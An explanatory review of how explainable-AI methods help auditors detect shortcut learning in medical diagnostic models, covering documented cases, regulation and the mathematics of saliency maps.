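# Explaining AI diagnostic decisions to auditors: what systematic reviews of explainable AI in medicine show about detecting shortcuts

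## Shortcuts in diagnostic models and what an auditor has to check

A diagnostic model takes a medical image or a patient's record and returns a score for how likely a disease is. Most models that read medical images are deep neural networks. Developers show the network thousands of labelled examples, and a training procedure adjusts millions of internal numbers until the scores agree with the labels. Nobody writes down the rule the network ends up with. Explainable AI (XAI) covers methods meant to recover some account of that rule. Researchers offer these methods to auditors, meaning anyone who must judge a model they did not build. Systematic reviews, which gather the published studies on a question through a declared search, summarize what XAI research has measured in medicine.

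Much of the interest in explanations comes from one kind of failure, in which a model relies on a shortcut. A shortcut is a feature that predicts the label in the available data but has no medical bearing on it, such as a hospital's tag in the corner of an X-ray. Some researchers write of spurious correlations or confounders instead, or of the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions but was responding to the questioners' faces. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) distinguishes a correlation in the data from a model's reliance on it. An auditor can find the correlation by examining the data, but has to examine the model to determine whether it uses that correlation.

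### Why test accuracy misses a shortcut

A hypothetical dataset contains 1,000 chest X-rays from hospital A, where 80% of the patients have the disease, and 1,000 from hospital B, where 10% do. A model that uses only the hospital tag classifies everyone at A as diseased and everyone at B as healthy. It is right about 800 patients at A and 900 at B, for an overall accuracy of 85%.

The usual measure in this field is AUROC, the chance that a model scores a random diseased case higher than a random healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5. The tag-reading model's AUROC on the pooled images is about 0.85 too. But it gives every patient in hospital A the same score, so it cannot rank them, and its AUROC there is 0.5. The same is true in hospital B, where it also misses all 100 diseased patients.

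A held-out test set does not reveal the shortcut if its images come from the same two hospitals, because the tag predicts disease there just as well. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a toy network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training images, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new images with the same layout but dropped to random guessing when the shapes moved. At least three rules fit the original images equally well (the shape, the number of white pixels, the position), and testing on images with the same layout cannot show which one the network learned. Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the problem, because large datasets also have systematic biases.

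### Documented cases

Real hospital data can closely resemble the invented example. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Pneumonia labels appeared on 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images and 1.2% of the NIH images. Ranking the pooled images by hospital alone gives an AUROC of 0.861. The network trained on both sites reached 0.931 on the pooled test images, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai and 0.733 within the NIH. It scored 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University, which had supplied no training data. A separate network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images.

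The team also tested whether the difference in prevalence was the cause. They built training sets of equal size that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two hospitals. With 5% prevalence at each hospital, the network scored 0.739 on pooled test images and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the pooled score rose to 0.899 while the Indiana score fell to 0.641. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its scores are rough, but the direction of the change is clear enough.

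Geirhos and colleagues later described the original network as predicting reasonably well "without learning much about pneumonia at all". That seems too harsh, because within each hospital the network did about as well as networks trained at that hospital alone (0.802 and 0.750). The shortcut mainly inflated the pooled figure, the one a developer would be tempted to report.

In *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019) collected 23,602 hip radiographs from 9,024 patients. Their network detected fractures with an AUROC of 0.78, and networks trained on the same images identified the scanner model with an AUROC of 1.00. The team then rebuilt the test set in stages to make patients with and without a fracture more alike. The AUROC for fractures was 0.76 after matching on age and sex, and 0.67 after matching on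 all recorded patient traits, such as body mass index and recent falls. When the team also matched on hospital variables such as the scanner, the department and the priority of the order, it fell to 0.52, no better than chance.

When Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching test on another group's hip fracture model, its AUROC stayed at 0.99, although they had fewer variables to match on. A result for one model and its data therefore does not necessarily apply to other models that perform the same task. Later summaries of the study can be imprecise. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) lists it as a case of scanner identity predicting fracture labels perfectly, but the perfect score was for identifying the scanner from the image.

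Models that detect pneumothorax, which is air trapped between the lung and the chest wall, can use its treatment as a shortcut. Doctors commonly treat it with a chest drain, a tube that shows up on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examined a network trained on a large public set of chest X-rays. Of the pneumothorax cases in the test set, 80% already had a drain. The network's AUROC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 for cases with a drain and 0.77 for cases without one. An untreated pneumothorax can kill, while a treated one is usually benign, so the network did worst on the patients who most needed it. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) attributed much of a known performance gap between male and female patients to drains, because the gap was no longer significant once the researchers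 balanced the data for them.

The usual definition of a shortcut, from Geirhos and colleagues, is a rule that does well on standard benchmarks but fails to transfer to harder conditions. Chest drains fit this definition poorly because they are routine treatment, so a model that relies on them could do well at many new hospitals. Zech and colleagues warned that a model that exploits common medical practice may generalize and still be of little clinical use. External validation, which means testing on data from an institution that supplied no training data, is therefore a poor check for reliance on drains, although it works well for hospital tags.

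The most recent case concerns photoacoustic imaging, a young technique that sends laser pulses into tissue and records the ultrasound that comes back. Bender, Knopp and colleagues (2026), in *Photoacoustic device fingerprints induce bias in deep learning models*, compared four scanners of the same model and found that each left its own pattern in the images. They then used calf images of 295 people, 153 with peripheral artery disease, from two of the scanners. Even after five correction steps meant to remove known artefacts, a network identified the scanner with an AUROC of 1.0. On patches 3 millimetres square, about 1% of the image, it reached 0.98 with several laser wavelengths and 0.74 with one.

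Recognizing the scanner does no harm by itself. Bender and colleagues trained disease models on datasets with different degrees of correlation between scanner and disease. With no correlation, the early layers of the network still encoded the scanner, but the model performed similarly on both machines. Bias was already evident at a correlation of 0.25, and at a perfect correlation the predictions depended only on the scanner. The disease (AUROC of about 0.77) was much harder to detect than the scanner, which probably made the model more likely to use the shortcut. However, the two machines were different versions of the same scanner model, so some of the features that distinguished them may come from the version rather than the individual machine.

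### What makes a shortcut hard to find

A radiologist can see some shortcuts, such as a drain or the metal token that technicians place in the corner of an X-ray. Experts can't recognize a scanner's noise pattern, however, and Geirhos and colleagues note that networks also pick up high-frequency patterns almost invisible to the human eye. Even a visible shortcut can go unnoticed for a long time. At Mount Sinai, the emergency department's archived X-rays had inverted colours and distinctive text, and a network could separate them from inpatient X-rays without error. Zech and colleagues noticed the inversion only afterwards, when they went through the images by hand.

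It also matters whether a shortcut sits in one spot or spreads over the image, because a single spot is easy to cover. Clues to hospital identity took both forms. The metal token was a strong clue, but when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of about 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. Cropping out the token would therefore have left the shortcut in place. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) also finds signs, though not conclusive ones, of shortcuts spread across many regions in CheXpert, another large chest X-ray collection. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh, 2025) reports that the two forms leave distinct traces across a network's layers, so a check that works for one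 may not work for the other.

Shortcuts sometimes lie outside the diseased organ, where they would look out of place to an auditor. In *Mask of truth*, Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024) trained networks on chest X-rays from the PadChest dataset after blacking out a box around the lungs. The networks still reached an AUROC of at least 0.74 on all five conditions tested. Their lowest score was for pneumonia, on which a simple model given only birth year, sex and the X-ray view scored 0.60. Networks trained on whole images did better on images with the lungs removed than on images showing only the lungs.

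Part of this result can be explained without shortcuts. An enlarged heart lies outside the lungs, fluid around the lungs can show beyond their outline, and a cut-out lung on a black background looks different from the whole X-rays used to train the network. The pneumonia result is harder to explain this way. The pattern also doesn't hold for every kind of image. When the same team hid the optic disc in eye photographs, the performance of networks trained to detect glaucoma fell to chance or near it, which is the desired result.

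A shortcut is harder for an auditor to detect when it lies inside the organ being examined. A chest drain runs into the space where air collects in a pneumothorax, and the photoacoustic fingerprint was in the tissue itself.

The remaining distinction is whether anyone suspected the shortcut. If someone did, and the hospital recorded the variable, the auditor can split or match the test set by that variable, as Badgeley and colleagues did. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that this standard approach misses any property of the image signal that nobody recorded.

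Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried other methods, including error review by a radiologist and automatic grouping of images. The radiologist discovered the drain problem after noticing how many of the pneumothorax cases the network missed had no drain. Automatic grouping of the pneumothorax images also showed the problem, with drains in 17% of the high-error group and 84% of the low-error group. On a set of bone X-rays, the same automatic method produced no useful groups.

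### Who audits, and what they must find out

Several kinds of people judge diagnostic models. Regulators decide whether a product may go on sale. In the European Union it needs a CE mark, so conformity assessors check it against the legal requirements. *Explainable AI in Healthcare* (Barbosa, Carvalho and colleagues, 2026) notes that these requirements do not prescribe any particular explanation method. A hospital's safety officer has the narrower task of judging whether the model is safe on that hospital's own scanners and patients. Independent reviewers may have only published results, or access to the model's outputs through a vendor's interface. What each can check depends heavily on access, since matching requires patient records and some explanation methods require the network's internal workings.

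Before deployment they need answers to roughly the same questions:

- What, apart from the disease, predicts the label in the training data? Hospital, scanner, department, treatment and patient traits have all done so in documented cases.
- Does the model rely on any of it? The photoacoustic study shows that a network can encode the scanner without its predictions depending on it.
- How well does the model do where the shortcut gives no help, for example within a single hospital or on untreated patients?
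- Which patients bear the errors, and how serious is a missed diagnosis for them?
- Can someone later reconstruct how a given output came about? This is traceability. It covers the record of what happened, including which version of the model ran, and an account of which inputs mattered.

An auditor cannot answer any of these questions from an overall accuracy figure. This seems to be true of the newest systems too. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that models combining images and text can fail badly on particular findings even when their average accuracy is good. A model with no known shortcut can also fail on a subgroup. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report that the hip fracture model that held up under matching caught 98.1% of fractures overall but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

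### Plausible and faithful explanations

Explanation methods are supposed to help most with finding out what a model relies on. Auditors usually encounter post hoc methods, which are separate from the model and explain its output after training has finished. Many of them compute attributions, which are numbers that show how much each input feature or pixel contributed to the output. A saliency map displays attributions as a heatmap over the image. A surrogate model is a simple model that a person can read and that imitates the complex one.

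An explanation can be judged on its plausibility, meaning how convincing it is to humans, and on its faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflects the model's actual reasoning. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes these definitions from Jacovi and Goldberg. Their own paper, *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), is about language software, but its main demand, that researchers should evaluate faithfulness explicitly and separately from plausibility, applies equally to X-rays. They also treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, so the useful question is how faithful an explanation is and how often.

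Suppose an auditor receives a heatmap from one of the PadChest networks that did better on images with the lungs removed than on images of the lungs alone. The image shows pneumonia, and the heatmap is bright only over the lower right lung. A radiologist would find this sensible because pneumonia occurs there. But suppose blacking out the lung barely changes the score, while blacking out the surroundings sends it towards chance. The heatmap is then plausible but unfaithful. The radiologist's approval confirms only that pneumonia can occur in the highlighted region, and gives no evidence of what the network used.

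A heatmap can also mislead even when it marks the right place. In the photoacoustic images, a patch of calf tissue 3 millimetres across contains both the tissue's response to the laser and a pattern specific to the scanner. A heatmap that correctly marks the patch does not show which of the two the network used.

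## Why auditors and regulators ask for explanations

Many people who approve or oversee diagnostic models want explanations, mostly for practical reasons, even though a heatmap can look right and still misrepresent how the model reached its decision.

### The case for explaining a finished model

The European Commission's *AI Act* page justifies the EU's law on artificial intelligence partly by saying that it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a decision. An auditor usually receives a diagnostic model after its developers have finished it, and cannot have them rebuild it in a form that is easier to interpret. Saliency maps and surrogate models are suitable for auditors because they work on existing models. Some surrogate methods need only the model's outputs, so a reviewer can use them with just a vendor's interface.

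Supporters also like that these methods attach a reason to each decision. A test score summarises results for many patients, while a heatmap or a list of attributions can be used to examine a single misdiagnosed patient. Hospitals can store the reasons with the predictions and compare them over time. If a model's heatmaps centre on the lungs in January and on the image borders in June, someone should find out what changed (perhaps a new scanner), and this shift may be visible in the heatmaps before the error rate changes.

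The argument most relevant to shortcuts is that explanations can reveal them. *To explain or not to explain*, an article on clinical decision support, lists as one merit of explainability that it lets users verify that a system does not rely on artefacts or noise in the training data. "Verify" seems too strong, because a system may still use a shortcut when its heatmap is bright only over the lungs, although a heatmap that is brightest on a hospital's metal token is a good reason to suspect one.

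### A proposal for the NHS

*Embedding Explainable AI in NHS Clinical Safety* (Gigiu, 2025) describes in detail how explanations could serve as safety evidence in Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Its Explainability-Enabled Clinical Safety Framework (ECSF) is a personal proposal by Gigiu, a nurse and independent researcher, and is not NHS policy.

It builds on two existing NHS standards for health software, DCB0129 for manufacturers and DCB0160 for the organizations that deploy it. Both require a hazard log, which lists what could go wrong, the controls against it and the supporting evidence. Both also require a clinical safety case, which argues that the remaining risk is acceptable. Gigiu's complaint is that the standards assume predictable software and leave open how anyone should document a model's transparency or its drift over time. The ECSF adds no new documents. It specifies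 which explanations belong in the existing ones, at five checkpoints:

| Checkpoint | Explanations | Where they go |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard identification | Attributions averaged over many patients, checks for bias | Hazard log |
| Validation | Explanations of single cases, compared with clinical expectations | Risk management file and safety case |
| Clinical evaluation | Heatmaps and similar displays, reviewed by clinicians | Clinical evaluation report |
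| Risk control | Summary of the findings, linked to the safety arguments | Safety case |
| Monitoring after release | Changes in explanations over time | Surveillance plan and reports |

Signs that a model relies on a shortcut go into the hazard log, as do attributions that change between runs.

Gigiu illustrates the process with a simulated early-warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Averaged attributions showed that the model gave a lot of weight to age and white blood cell count but too little to lactate and breathing rate. It might therefore miss patients with unusual symptoms, so this risk was added to the hazard log with an analysis of the possible harm and a plan to reduce it. After the model was retrained on augmented data, the attributions were better balanced, and explanations of single cases agreed with the expected physiology. These results went into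 the safety case, and the surveillance plan included periodic audits to check whether the attributions had drifted.

The example illustrates the paperwork clearly but is weak evidence of improved safety, because Gigiu gives no figures for missed sepsis cases before and after retraining. The validation step also checks whether explanations agree with what clinicians expect, which tests their plausibility. A model could pass this test while relying on a shortcut that its explanations do not show.

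Gigiu anticipates part of this problem. Two recommended methods, SHAP (which computes attributions) and LIME (which fits a surrogate model near one case), can give different results depending on how they sample the data, so under the ECSF explanations should come with measures of stability. Gigiu describes explanations as "corroborative rather than conclusive", because their faithfulness and completeness are uncertain, and recommends using them to complement tests of performance, bias and safety. Elsewhere in the paper, Gigiu calls them core safety evidence rather than supplementary material, which is hard to reconcile with that caution. The cautious version is easier to defend. In practice, it would probably mean that a suspicious attribution is enough to open an entry in the hazard log, but that closing the entry takes more evidence than a reassuring attribution. Nobody had tried the framework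 in a live NHS setting when Gigiu published it.

### What happened and why: two senses of traceability

Traceability has two parts, a record of what happened and an account of why it happened. An auditor should keep them apart because they need different evidence. Attributions are meant to supply the account of why. *Explainability for artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Amann, Blasimme and colleagues, 2020) defines explainability as what allows a person to reconstruct why an AI system produced its output.

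Suppose a model gives a chest X-ray a score of 0.91 for pneumothorax, and the patient turns out not to have one. The hospital's log contains the image, the preprocessing settings, the model version, the score, the alarm threshold and what the radiologist did next. An investigator doesn't need a saliency map to run the same version on the same image and check that it returns 0.91, or to find out from the log whether the vendor updated the software the day before or whether the radiologist overrode the alarm.

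The log does not explain the score of 0.91. If the patient had a chest drain, for example, the log cannot show whether the drain raised the score. The log can still help an auditor look for shortcuts. If it records the scanner used for each image, the auditor can compare false alarms across scanners without any explanation method. A heatmap is of little use without a log, because an auditor who doesn't know which version of the model produced it can't tell whether it applies to the version now in use. Gigiu recommends linking every stored explanation to a hash of the model or data. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and it changes if the file does.

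*Audit-as-code* (Muhammad, Yow and Alsenan, 2026) presents a proof of concept for software that checks a model automatically before each release. The software scores traceability and explainability separately, each from 0 to 1. The traceability score covers versions of the data and model, logs, and whether someone else can reproduce the results. The explainability score covers whether explanations are faithful, stable and usable. A model qualifies for full deployment only if each score reaches the minimum for the model's level of risk. The overall readiness score uses the lower of the two, so excellent records cannot make up for poor explanations. This rule is sensible if the explainability score really measures faithfulness, which is much harder to check than whether a log file exists.

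Xu (2026), in *From “assistant” to “autonomous”*, argues that for generative models, which write text, a record of how the model was used matters more than an explanation of its advice. This is partly because a language model's rationale for its advice is simply more output and may not match how the model arrived at the advice. Xu proposes Clinical Algorithmic Audit Trails, which would store where the model came from, the sources it retrieved, its prompts and outputs, and what the clinician did with them, with cryptographic protection against tampering. In Xu's view, courts and regulators need these records to assign liability, and explanations and monitoring after release should complement them.

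Xu uses invented cases to illustrate what an audit record can reveal. In one, a sepsis model recommends antibiotics and cites a rise in the patient's lactate from 2.1 to 3.8 over six hours. The patient's file contains no such values, so comparing it with the stored output exposes the fabrication. In another, a chatbot assesses suicide risk under nominal supervision, but clinicians have accepted 99% of its "low-risk" results over the past year. That rate strongly suggests that the human check is mostly a formality, which a saliency map could not have shown. The audit trails are still a proposal and, as Xu acknowledges, need empirical validation.

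### What the rules require

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024, but its main requirements for diagnostic models do not apply yet. AI that is a medical device, or a safety component of one, counts as high-risk if the device rules require an outside body to assess it, as they do for most diagnostic software. Under the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, the high-risk requirements apply to such products from 2 August 2028, a year later than originally planned. Several of them concern an auditor:

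- Article 11 requires technical documentation, including the system's general logic, its data and its tests.
- Article 12 requires that the system can record events automatically throughout its lifetime.
- Article 13 concerns transparency. In the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 13* page, systems must be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output", with "an appropriate type and degree of transparency".
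- Article 14 requires that the people overseeing a system can understand its relevant capacities and limitations and interpret its output correctly.

Articles 11 and 12 of the EU AI Act mainly concern the record of what happened. Articles 13 and 14 come closer to requiring an explanation of why it happened, but they don't specify how to provide one. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information* recommends explainability techniques to help meet Article 13, but this recommendation is not a legal requirement.

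Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that affect them. According to the European Commission's *Article 86* page, this right applies only to high-risk systems listed in Annex III, which covers sensitive uses such as hiring and the triage of emergency patients. The right does not cover a model that is high-risk only because it is a medical device. Where the right applies, the explanation must cover the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements, and an organization could describe both without computing any attributions.

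Harmonized standards may eventually be more specific, since the law presumes that a system complies if it follows them. Only one such standard, on quality management, had appeared according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026. The amended Act exempts models on the market before August 2028 until their design changes significantly, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. For some years, auditors will probably still encounter diagnostic models that never had to satisfy Articles 11 to 14.

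The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which already applies, requires software to perform reliably and repeatably for its intended use, and developers to verify and validate it. It does not require them to explain individual outputs. By August 2027 the Commission must specify where other product laws, including the device rules, already protect people equally well, so that parts of the AI Act need not also apply. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further. In *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk*, the law firm Taylor Wessing expects the proposal to make the device rules the primary framework for medical AI. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the committee has since approved a version that keeps most of the proposal.

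In January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issued draft guidance recommending that developers of AI-enabled devices describe the model, its data and its performance in different groups of patients. FDA guidance is not binding. A separate FDA guidance, whose 2026 version Xu discusses, exempts some decision-support software from device regulation if a health professional can independently review the basis for each recommendation. US law excludes software that analyses medical images from this exemption, so a developer of an X-ray model cannot qualify by providing explanations.

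British practice relies on the two NHS standards, which Gigiu describes as covering process and documentation but not interpretability. In 2021, the FDA, Health Canada and the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) also published joint principles for machine learning, which include giving users clear information and considering how well people and AI perform together. None of these European, American or British rules requires saliency maps, surrogate models or any other specific explanation method.

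### Should explanations be compulsory?

Ethicists disagree about whether medical AI should have to be explainable. Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024), in *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, searched three databases for work published since 2016 and found 44 articles that took a position and gave reasons. Seventeen supported a general requirement and 27 opposed one. In ten of the 27, the answer depended on the context, such as how risky the decision is or whether patients have any alternative. Three of the 17 supporting articles accept only models simple enough to understand directly, so heatmaps or surrogates could satisfy the requirement in the other 14.

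These numbers measure opinion among ethicists. The review left out technical and empirical studies, so it is not evidence about how well explanation methods work. Freyer and colleagues read the AI Act as already requiring medical AI either to be explainable by design or to use post hoc methods. But the passages they quote come from the 2021 proposal, which required overseers to "fully understand" a system's capacities and limitations. Article 14 of the adopted Act changed this to "properly understand", and neither version specifies a type of explanation.

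The main argument against requiring explanations is that it would hold AI to a double standard. Alex London argued in 2019 that doctors rely on many treatments that nobody fully understands, because studies show that they work. Supporters of explanations reply that evidence about an AI system's performance is more likely to be confounded. The reply is strong when the concern is shortcuts. In a randomized trial, the drug a patient receives does not depend on the hospital, whereas in a test set from the training hospitals, disease is still correlated with hospital. But the reply supports requiring better tests at least as much as requiring explanations.

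The two sides also disagree about bias. Four of the articles argue that explanations help people find it. Da Silva answers that a post hoc explanation can make a biased decision look justified and so create a false sense of security. Other opponents accept that explanations are useful to developers but want regular audits once a system is in clinical use.

Much of the remaining debate concerns responsibility and consent. Adams holds that people can be held accountable for a medical decision only if they can give reasons for it. Kempt and Nagel reply that a doctor who disagrees with an opaque system can ask a colleague for a second opinion. On consent, supporters of explainability argue that patients cannot share in a decision they do not understand, while several opponents think it is enough to tell patients about the risks and benefits. Some opponents add that opaque models are more accurate,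 and supporters respond that nobody has properly demonstrated this trade-off.

Most opponents still want a good deal of openness. Ploug and Holm, for example, want patients to be able to contest a result, which requires enough information about the system's data, possible biases, performance and role in the decision. An auditor could check most of this information using documents and tests. Hildt (2025), in *What Is the Role of Explainability in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, considers the dispute unresolved, partly because there is too little empirical data, and recommends examining particular systems and uses instead of explainability in general.

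### The "false hope" objection

In the best-known criticism, *The False Hope of Current Approaches to Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021) argue that current methods are unlikely to provide the trust, transparency or protection from bias that people expect of them in decisions about individual patients. A heatmap for pneumonia marks a region, but the doctor still has to guess what in that region mattered, which could be cloudy lung tissue, the outline of the heart or a pattern left by the scanner. People tend to assume that the model used what they would have used. The explanation itself is also not guaranteed to be accurate. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend rigorous internal and external validation instead, and caution against making explainability a condition for clinical use.

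Ghassemi and colleagues' objection is narrower than their paper's title suggests. It concerns decisions about individual patients, and they accept that explanations can be useful for developing and auditing models. An auditor checking 500 heatmaps for bright corners does not need every heatmap to be right. But checking more heatmaps does not resolve the ambiguity within a highlighted region.

Verdicchio and Perin, whose article is in Freyer and colleagues' review, also defend explanations for individual decisions, arguing that they may help doctors recognize unreliable suggestions. Only studies with doctors can settle this claim. Three other articles in the review agree that post hoc methods are flawed but conclude that hospitals should use only models that are understandable by design. This is little help to an auditor who has to judge a finished image network. Gigiu responds to the objection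 by asking that explanations include their uncertainty and that safety officers never rely on them alone.

Ghassemi and colleagues prefer validation to explanations, but validation also has gaps. For example, it can miss a model's reliance on chest drains. A heatmap that was bright along the drain might have revealed this problem, although the radiologist working with Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found it without a heatmap.

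## How saliency maps and surrogate models are computed

Different methods can produce heatmaps that highlight different parts of the same X-ray, even for the same network, because each method does a different calculation. An auditor who receives a heatmap should therefore find out which method and settings produced it.

In the formulas below, $x$ is the input, $x_i$ is one of its features (such as a pixel in an image or a blood test result in a patient's record), and $S(x)$ is the model's score for the disease. A network usually computes a raw score, which can be any number, and then converts it to a probability between 0 and 1. Most of the methods can explain either the raw score or the probability.

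### Input gradients

The simplest saliency map comes from Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*. If the score were a weighted sum of the pixels, the weights would show how much each pixel counted. A deep network is more complicated, but near a particular image $x^0$ a weighted sum approximates its score:

$$S(x) \approx b + \sum_i w_i x_i, \qquad w_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i} \text{ at } x = x^0$$

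Here $b$ is a constant and $w_i$ is the gradient for pixel $i$, the rate at which the score rises as that pixel alone gets brighter. The heatmap shows the size of each gradient without its sign, so the reader can't tell from it whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Software computes all the gradients in one backward pass through the network, from the score to the pixels.

A gradient measures how sensitive the score is to a small change in a feature, which can be very different from how much the feature contributed. A gradient map can therefore miss a shortcut that has pushed the score to its maximum. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example that can be applied to shortcuts. Let $t$ be the brightness of a hospital's metal token in an image, and let the score be $1 - \max(0, 1 - t)$. The score rises from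 0 to 1 as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays at 1. If the token has brightness 2, the gradient is zero, so the heatmap leaves the token dark, even though the score would be 0 without it.

The method has few settings. Simonyan and colleagues averaged the maps from ten cropped and mirrored copies of each image, which changes the result somewhat. When a network chooses between several diagnoses, the map also depends on whether the gradient is computed for the raw score or the probability, because a pixel can raise the probability of pneumonia merely by lowering the score for another disease.

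### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by adding up gradients along a path. The path starts at a baseline image $x'$, usually all black, and brightens steadily until it reaches the real image:

$$IG_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The number $\alpha$ is the fraction of the path covered, so the integral is the average gradient for feature $i$ along the path. Multiplying this average by $x_i - x'_i$, the total change in that feature, gives the attribution. In the token example, the baseline is 0 and the input is 2. The gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average is 0.5 and the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole score.

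The attributions always add up to the difference between the score of the image and the score of the baseline:

$$\sum_i IG_i(x) = S(x) - S(x')$$

Software approximates the integral with a sum over a series of steps. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the total within 5% of the right value, and they recommend checking the total and adding steps if it is off. An auditor can ask for this check, but it confirms only that the software computed the integral accurately.

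The baseline has more influence on the result. Because the formula multiplies by $x_i - x'_i$, a black pixel gets an attribution of zero when the baseline is black, however much the network relied on it. Air looks dark on a chest X-ray, so a network could detect a pneumothorax from the dark band of air around the lung, but the map would give that band almost no attribution. With a white baseline, white pixels would get zero instead. Sundararajan and colleagues advise choosing a baseline with a score near zero and no visible content, but they note that an image of random noise also qualifies, so more than one baseline fits their advice.

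Sundararajan and colleagues also applied the method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina, using a black baseline. The attributions concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions, and were positive around the edges and negative inside. They inferred that the network focuses on lesion boundaries. An unsigned input gradient map could not have shown this contrast.

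Much of the method's appeal comes from axioms, which are properties that any attribution ought to have. For example, a feature that never affects the score should get zero, and two networks that give the same output for every input should get the same attributions. Sundararajan and colleagues argued that only integrated gradients satisfies a particular set of such axioms. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims, and establishes uniqueness under four different sets of axioms. The method still requires someone to choose the baseline.

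### Grad-CAM

Most image networks of the past decade are convolutional, meaning that they pass small filters over the image in many layers. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers showing where its pattern appears. The grids in the last layers are coarse, but their patterns are the most closely related to the diagnosis. Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, introduced, combines these last feature maps into one heatmap:

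$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{u,v}\frac{\partial S}{\partial A_k(u,v)}, \qquad L(u,v) = \max\Big(0,\ \sum_k \alpha_k A_k(u,v)\Big)$$

$A_k(u,v)$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $u$ and column $v$, and $Z$ is the number of cells in the grid. The weight $\alpha_k$ is the average gradient over the grid, so it is large if the score rises when pattern $k$ gets stronger. The heatmap $L$ is the weighted sum of the feature maps with negative values set to zero, which removes any evidence against the disease. Software then enlarges the heatmap to the size of the X-ray.

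A Grad-CAM heatmap shows smooth blobs because it is enlarged from a coarse grid. *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?* (Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria, 2026) used X-rays 320 pixels wide and a last grid of 10 by 10 cells, so each cell stands for a square of 32 by 32 pixels. A map this coarse can't trace a thin chest drain. The important feature may also lie outside a bright cell's square, because each cell responds to a larger area of the image.

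The main setting in Grad-CAM is the layer used to compute the map. Earlier layers have finer grids, but Selvaraju and colleagues found that their maps distinguished between classes much less well. The choice of layer is more open in vision transformers, which divide the image into patches. Chapagai and colleagues used the patch values entering the attention step of the last block, and measured how strongly each explanation was concentrated on the chest. For the transformer, the Grad-CAM results correlated poorly with those of LIME and SHAP (0.08 to 0.22), although the LIME and SHAP results correlated fairly well with each other (0.51 to 0.62).

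### Why a class activation map repeats the score

Many convolutional networks end in a simple way. They average each of the last feature maps over the grid, multiply the averages by learned weights and add the results. For these networks, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015), in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*, had already shown how to draw a heatmap without any gradients. Their class activation map is

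$$M(u,v) = \sum_k w_k A_k(u,v)$$

where $w_k$ is the weight that the network gives to feature map $k$ for the disease. If the grid has $H$ rows and $W$ columns and the last layer adds a constant $b$, the raw score is

$$S = b + \sum_k w_k \left(\frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} A_k(u,v)\right)$$

The order of the two sums makes no difference, so the sum over feature maps can go inside:

$$S - b = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v}\sum_k w_k A_k(u,v) = \frac{1}{HW}\sum_{u,v} M(u,v)$$

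The raw score is therefore the average of the heatmap plus the constant $b$. For example, if a four-cell grid has map values 8, 1, 1 and 0, and $b$ is −1, the average is 2.5 and the raw score is 1.5. Any other four-cell map with the same total gives the same score, including one with the 8 in a different corner or one with 2.5 in every cell.

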